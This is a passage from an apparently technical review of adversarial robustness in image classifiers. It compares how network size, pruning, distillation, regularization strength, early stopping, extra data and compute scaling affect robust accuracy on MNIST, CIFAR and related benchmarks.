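They also tested whether a small network benefits from inheriting part of a large network's starting weights. This follows the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small one that can train well alone from its original starting weights. At width 1, every attempt collapsed. At width 2, training also failed with weights inherited from widths 4 and 16, but weights from width 8 gave 97.36% clean and 90.19% robust accuracy. They write in their summary that inherited weights cannot produce a small robust network, but the width 8 result contradicts this.

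Ding and colleagues also trained a network of this size successfully. At width 2, the results change with the starting weights, which is hard to explain if the network is too small to represent a robust classifier.

### Small networks taught by large ones

Distillation leaves the small network's design free. A small network, the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities that a trained network, the teacher, gives to each label. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined this with adversarial training:

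$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x+\delta),\, T(x)\big)\big]$$

S is the student, T is the teacher, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. PGD computes the perturbation δ to raise the student's loss, so the student learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image.

The student was MobileNetV2, a design for mobile phones with about 2.3 million parameters. The teachers were a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million and a wide residual network with 46.2 million. The wide teacher was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The table gives the student's CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8.

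| How the student trained | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| Taught by an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 | 81.22% | 47.95% |
| Taught by the ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| Taught by the wide network | 82.63% | 50.42% |

Training with a teacher raised the robust accuracy of a student network of fixed size by up to 3.5 percentage points. The advantage remained against 1,000-step PGD (49.98% versus 46.51%), but all the attacks in the comparison used gradients. The student did not collapse without a teacher, so this experiment concerns the gradual gains from size, not the minimum size needed to avoid collapse.

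On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, the student reached 22.80% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone and 27.64% with the wide network as teacher. The teacher scored 28.36%. With 5% of the teacher's parameters, the student came within a point of that score, but it was 4.4 points less accurate on clean images.

These gains do not seem to come mainly from the teacher's size. The two teachers produced almost equally robust students on CIFAR-10, although one had four times as many parameters as the other. The ResNet-18 teacher had a robust accuracy of only 44.46%, lower than its student's. A second ResNet-18, the same size as the teacher, reached 51.21% after learning from it.

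Part of the gain may come from reduced overfitting. Goldblum and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, long enough for robust overfitting to set in, and a teacher's probabilities are harder to memorise than bare labels. The ResNet-18 of Ye and colleagues reached 49.31% without a teacher at its lowest test loss, although against a slightly weaker attack. If this is right, distillation shows that ordinary adversarial training leaves networks less robust than they could be, but this problem is different from the one that makes tiny MNIST networks collapse.

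### How much of the requirement comes from training

The pruning results give a rough estimate of how much of small networks' failure comes from training. The width-1 network trained from scratch has lower robust accuracy than the width-16 one, and the estimate is the share of that gap that pruning closes.

| Network | Gap between widths 1 and 16 | Closed by pruning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 83.3 points | 80.8 points | 97% |
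| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 28.7 points | 22.4 points | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.9 points | 3.6 points | 24% |

Each share is a minimum for the part of the gap due to training, because a better method might close more of it. The collapse of the smallest networks is therefore mostly a training failure on both datasets. The slower gains from width on CIFAR-10 look less like a training failure, because 11.3 of the 14.9 points separating the narrowest ResNet-18 from the widest remained after pruning.

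Those 11.3 points may reflect a limit on what the narrow ResNet can represent. Networks pruned to its size reached 37.8% to 38.0%, whether they started at width 2, 4, 8 or 16. If the method had missed better weights, the results would probably have varied more, though a shortcoming shared by all four runs could also explain the agreement. Clean accuracy was about 64% each time, compared with 84.23% for the same network after standard training.

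Theory does not yet show which explanation is right, because the lower bounds on capacity leave out constants. Further pruning or distillation also cannot prove that no better small network exists.

Pruning and distillation also do not remove the need for capacity during training. Both begin with another trained network, usually a larger one, so they save memory and computation mainly when the classifier is in use. Raising ε gradually does train the small network directly, but Liu and colleagues showed that it prevents collapse only on MNIST.

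## How much of the gain comes from size rather than from tuning, data and compute?

Mądry and colleagues trained their narrow and wide CIFAR-10 networks with the same recipe. The best recipe may depend on width, so this kind of comparison can misjudge how much size contributes. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) by varying both the width and how strongly training weighted robustness.

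### Correct answers and stable answers

They split the worst-case loss for an image into two parts:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in S}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The first part is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the most that an attack can add to it. At λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, leaving only the loss on the attacked image, which Mądry and colleagues used for training. At λ = 0.5 the formula becomes the equal mix of clean and attacked images that Goodfellow and colleagues used. A larger λ puts more weight on resisting the attack. TRADES has the same structure, but its second part penalizes changes in the network's output.

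An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly and the attack cannot change that label. Wu and colleagues used the term "perturbation stability" for the share of images whose label does not change, whether or not it is correct. A network that gives every image the same label, as the collapsed MNIST networks did, has perfect stability.

The table gives averages over three runs for 34-layer wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at λ = 6 and attacked with 20-step PGD at ε = 8. The last column is stability minus robust accuracy.

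| Width factor | Clean | Stability | Robust | Stable but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 21.52% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 13.82% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 13.07% |

Clean accuracy rose with width while stability fell, and Wu and colleagues took the drop in stability as a sign that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. The last column suggests that vulnerability changed little with width. PGD pushes an image away from its true label, so an image that the network already gets wrong usually keeps its wrong answer and counts as stable. The narrowest network's high stability therefore comes largely from its many mistakes. Among the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the attack changed the answer for 37% at width 1 and 36% at widths 5 and 10.

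Their claim has better support with ordinary PGD training at λ = 1, where the attack changed 38% of the correct predictions at width 1 and 41% at the two larger widths.

The network of width 5 was 0.27 points more robust than the one of width 10, but this difference is smaller than the spread between runs at width 10 (0.39). Width 10 was ahead by 0.5 to 0.9 points under FAB, Square Attack and the C&W attack, which uses the gap between the scores instead of the usual loss. At λ = 6, quadrupling the parameters from width 5 to width 10 therefore added very little robustness, though it probably did no harm.

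### Why wide networks need more pressure

Wu and colleagues explained the drop in stability through the local Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the loss within the perturbation budget ε of an image. An attack can add at most εL to the loss. They proved that L is at most of order √(mH) in a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units, provided the weights stay close to their random starting values. Making the network ten times wider multiplies this bound by about 3.2.

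A higher upper bound on the slope doesn't show that the slope itself is higher, so the study also recorded the largest gradient across the 10 attack steps during training. This gradient was generally larger in wider networks.

Wu and colleagues' result and Bubeck and Sellke's law can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The law says that the smallest possible Lipschitz constant falls as parameters are added. It concerns the smoothest function that a network of a given size could represent, while Wu and colleagues' result concerns weights near their random initial values. A wide network may therefore have a smoother solution available but need stronger regularization to reach it.

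### Raising λ with width

The stronger push means using a larger λ. The next table compares robust accuracy at the usual λ with the best result among the values tried, shown in brackets.

| Training | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| TRADES, best λ | 48.01% (9) | 55.61% (12) | 56.43% (18) |
| PGD training, λ = 1 | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
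| PGD training, best λ | 49.24% (1.25) | 54.36% (1.75) | 55.78% (2) |

The best λ rose with width under both methods. With PGD training at λ = 1, the network of width 10 led the one of width 1 by 2.1 points, the same margin Mądry and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in width. With the best λ for each network, the lead was 6.5 points. On these figures, keeping λ fixed at 1 missed about two thirds of the gain available from greater width.

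That estimate is probably somewhat high. The 55.78% came at the largest λ tried and is 2.1 points above the result at λ = 1.75, although clean accuracy and stability barely changed between the two settings. With the λ = 1.75 result, the lead is 4.4 points. With TRADES, whose results change more smoothly, the lead grew from 6.4 to 8.4 points.

Some of the gain came with lower clean accuracy, which fell from 84.90% to 82.21% for the widest TRADES network when λ rose from 6 to 18. Even with tuning, widening the network from 5 to 10 added only 0.8 points.

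Searching for λ on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so researchers had usually tuned it on a small one and reused it. Wu and colleagues proposed a way to carry over something more useful, which they called width adjusted regularization. They tuned λ on a thin network and noted the ratio of the clean loss to the robust penalty at the end of training, which was 30 for a network of width 0.5 with λ = 6. While training the wide network, they kept adjusting λ:

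$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda + 0.1\,(30 - \text{clean loss}/\text{penalty}),\; 0\big)$$

If the wide network's penalty is too large, the ratio drops below 30 and λ rises. At width 10, λ settled at 16.4 and the network reached 56.46%, as good as the best of six manual trials, in 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Its training also used a different learning rate schedule to limit overfitting, so λ may not account for the whole difference.

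### Robust overfitting

When to stop training matters even more than λ. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. Robust test accuracy jumped shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200, and then fell until the end, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. Test accuracy rarely falls this way in ordinary training, and practitioners normally train for as long as they can.

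The table converts their error rates under PGD into accuracies.

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The CIFAR-10 drop is about four times the gain that Mądry and colleagues got by making their network ten times wider. The ImageNet figure is less precise, because accuracy still varied by about 9 points across the last few epochs. It comes from continuing to train a network that other researchers had released, and it shows that a million images do not prevent robust overfitting if training goes on long enough.

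Early stopping recovers nearly all of the lost robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the weights that scored highest. A ResNet-18 chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% when the test images themselves were used to choose the weights. Other remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave 50.9%; cutout, which masks part of each image, gave 51.2%; and penalties on weight size gave at most 47.0%.

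"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" found that newer training methods owed much of their advantage to early stopping. The published TRADES result was 56.6% accuracy against 20-step PGD. PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% against the same attack on the same network design. The paper concluded that PGD training, the older method, was as good as the newer ones.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared TRADES with PGD training, using early stopping for both. Against 40-step PGD, their robust accuracy was nearly identical, at 53.85% for TRADES and 53.87% for PGD training. Against a stronger combination of attacks, taken mostly from AutoAttack, TRADES led by 51.91% to 50.80%. Part of the disagreement over whether TRADES is better may therefore come from the attack used in the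 test.

Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks over a large range of widths. As width increased, robust error at the end of training rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent, while the lowest robust error reached during training kept falling. Networks of every width were considerably less robust at the end of training than at their best point.

These curves support the idea that the stopping rule explains why Ding and colleagues found a loss from extra width while Ye and colleagues found a steady gain. At the end of training, the wider of two models can do better or worse than the narrower one, depending on where their widths fall on the first curve.

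Wu and colleagues attribute most of the late drop in robust accuracy to lower stability, since clean accuracy does not fall in the same way. This is consistent with a network memorising how to resist attacks on its training images and becoming more vulnerable to attacks on new ones.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that some oversized networks fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new images, if the classes are well separated and the attack budget and data meet certain conditions. The capacity required depends on how smooth the true rule is. The proof constructs these networks, but PGD training may never find them.

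### Why robust learning can need more images

Overfitting suggests a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed that such a shortage can limit robustness whatever the network's size. Their main model has two classes of images, each image with d values. Class +1 has a hidden average pattern, class −1 has the same pattern with every sign reversed, and each value carries random noise.

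Suppose an image has 10,000 values, every entry in the pattern is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier uses a single labelled example as its weights, with the signs flipped if the label is −1. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small signal in each one adds up over 10,000 weights. A new image scores 10,000 on average in the direction of its true class, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so one example is enough for almost perfect clean accuracy.

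An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower that score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Because the weights are mostly noise, this sum is large, and the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, which makes the classifier wrong about half the time. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The attack then removes only about 2,900 of the 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 700, so the classifier almost always resists it.

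Schmidt and colleagues chose noise levels at which one example is enough for 1% clean error. They proved that a number of examples of order ε²√d is enough for 1% robust error. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, the error rate of guessing. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

The lower bound on the number of training examples holds for any classifier and unlimited computing time, so a larger network cannot make up for missing examples in this model. The capacity bounds of Gao and colleagues and of Bubeck and Sellke differ in this respect.

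Their second model shows how strongly the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. The model closely resembles Nakkiran's first task, and its input values are exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example for any perturbation budget below 1.

MNIST resembles this second model, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed thresholds on each pixel, like those learned by Mądry and colleagues' robust network. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust, even though the change had reduced its capacity. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values.

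The experiments on real images in "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" are consistent with its theory. A wide residual network fitted almost the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. For each amount of data, the paper reports the best result over several network sizes and training budgets, so a badly chosen network is unlikely to explain the difference.

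### Size and extra images in the same experiment

Gowal and colleagues trained networks of different sizes with and without extra training images, so the gain from size can be compared with the gain from data. The extra data were 500,000 images from a large collection of small web photographs. These had no reliable labels, so a classifier with standard training labeled them. All the networks were trained with 10-step PGD and early stopping. The figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 under the strong combination of attacks. The parameter counts, in millions, are calculated from the layer sizes.

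| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 images only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| WRN-28-15 | 82 | 51.79% | 59.81% |
| WRN-28-20 | 146 | 51.78% | 59.90% |
| WRN-40-10 | 56 | 51.89% | 59.47% |
| WRN-46-10 | 65 | 52.02% | 59.40% |
| WRN-46-15 | 147 | 52.74% | 60.56% |
| WRN-46-20 | 262 | 53.24% | 61.14% |

Increasing the number of parameters about sevenfold, from the first row of the table to the last, added 2.4 points without the extra images and 2.7 with them, or a little under 1 point per doubling. The extra images added about three times as much as the increase in size, with gains of 7.6 points for the smallest network and 7.9 for the largest. Small differences in the table are unreliable because ten runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, and each of the other figures comes from the better of two runs, chosen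 on validation images.

How the parameters are split between depth and width also matters. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 are almost the same size and took about as long to train, but the deeper one was more robust by 0.96 points without extra images and 0.66 with them. At 28 layers, increasing the width factor from 15 to 20 added almost no robustness. Without extra images, WRN-40-10 did as well as WRN-28-20 with well under half the parameters. Adding depth therefore seems to improve robustness more per parameter than adding width here, as long as the network is already fairly wide.

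Gowal and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked best. They switched to TRADES, averaged the weights over recent updates, replaced ReLU with SiLU, gave the extra images a larger share of each batch and lowered the learning rate more smoothly. The next table starts from the smallest network and adds one kind of change at a time.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, PGD training, CIFAR-10 images only | 50.80% | – |
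| Add 500,000 extra images | 58.41% | 7.6 |
| Improve the recipe at the same size | 62.76% | 4.4 |
| Enlarge to WRN-70-16 (267 million parameters) | 65.87% | 3.1 |

On this path, size accounts for about a fifth of the 15-point improvement, and extra images account for half. Making the changes in a different order would shift these shares slightly. The recipe step also includes a better selection of extra images, which gained the largest network about 0.8 points.

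Without extra images, the new recipe added 3.9 points to WRN-34-20 (186 million parameters). WRN-70-16, trained with the same recipe, scored only 0.3 points higher than WRN-34-20, though it is modestly larger.

With the new recipe and extra images, WRN-28-10 reached 62.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues, which has 10 million more parameters, scored 44.04%. Three years of work on recipes and data raised the robustness of networks of this size by almost 19 points.

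Extra compute raised robust accuracy when it went into more attack steps, but not when it went into more epochs. Training WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered its robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and with extra images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it by 1.4 points. Training with 10 attack steps instead of 4 roughly doubles the number of passes and added 2.9 points, with or without extra images. This was slightly more than the gain from using seven times as many parameters. Going from 10 to 16 steps added only about 0.5 points.

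Adding more images can also stop helping. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points when they enlarged the extra set from 200,000 images to 500,000, but lost 0.2 points when they doubled it to 1 million. They had started with the images that best matched the CIFAR-10 classes, so each enlargement added less relevant ones.

### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

Image generators have since removed the limit on the number of training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from network size and the amount of data, to networks trained on generated CIFAR-10 images. It used eight wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and sets of 5 to 100 million images. With rare exceptions, each network was trained on each image once, so the number of images also determined the length of training.

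The researchers' generators also varied in image quality, with FID scores from 35.5, which is poor, to 1.65. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and it is 0 when the two match.

The main formula gives the loss of a network with N parameters trained on D images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as it sees more images, and E is a floor that neither can lower. B and E depend on the quality of the images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a larger network has to train on fewer images. The best split follows by minimising the loss with the product ND held constant:

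$$N^* \propto \text{compute}^{a}, \quad D^* \propto \text{compute}^{b}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The fit gave a = 0.48 and b = 0.52, so the best use of ten times the compute is about 3.0 times the parameters and 3.3 times the images. Since a and b are nearly equal, α and β must be too, so the losses due to limited size and limited data shrink at almost the same rate.

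Fitting two other kinds of law gave similar results for good images. One of them, which takes the best sizes directly from the training curves, gave a = 0.56 and b = 0.43 for images with an FID of 1.76, and a = 0.73 and b = 0.27 for the worst images. When the additional images are poor, more of the compute should go to a larger network, though the loss will be higher at every budget.

*Scaling compute is not all you need for adversarial robustness* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study from about the same time, also examined how adversarial training scales, but its predictions did not account for image quality.

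### How far size and data can replace each other

All three laws implied that the leading CIFAR-10 network of 2023, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for the compute used to train it. The researchers spent the same compute on a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which by their formula could train on about 3.4 times as many images. It reached 71.59%. At a fixed amount of compute, a larger network can therefore be less robust than a smaller one, because its size uses compute that could have gone toward training on more data.

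Near the best split of compute between network size and number of training images, a network half the size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more compute, by training on about 2.2 times as many images. The smaller network then needs less memory and computation for every image it classifies.

Further from the best split, size and data can no longer substitute for each other. A smaller network has a larger first term, and more images reduce only the second. Once the first term alone equals the sum of both terms at the best split, no number of images will let the small network do better than that split. Likewise, a larger network cannot make up for too little data, which is the limit most CIFAR-10 networks trained without extra images face.

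The largest network in the study, WRN-94-16, trained on 500 million samples and scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Its training took more than 10²¹ operations. For 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the main law predicts a loss of 0.61, with a floor of 0.56 for unlimited size and data. With perfect images, it predicts a loss of 0.53 and a floor of 0.48. At that scale, perfect images would lower the loss by 0.08, while unlimited size and data would lower it by 0.05 at the current image quality.

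### A limit that none of them removes

When converted to accuracy, the law levels off near 90% even for perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors by the researchers' estimate. This extrapolates about nine powers of ten beyond their largest run, so it is only a rough guide to how hard the task would be.

They gathered separate evidence for the limit from the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each one. Assuming the people would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the level where the law flattens. With only three people and a generous assumption, the agreement could be partly luck.

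The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. This is consistent with the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, because an attacked image can look like a different class without being close to any particular image of that class.

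Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.
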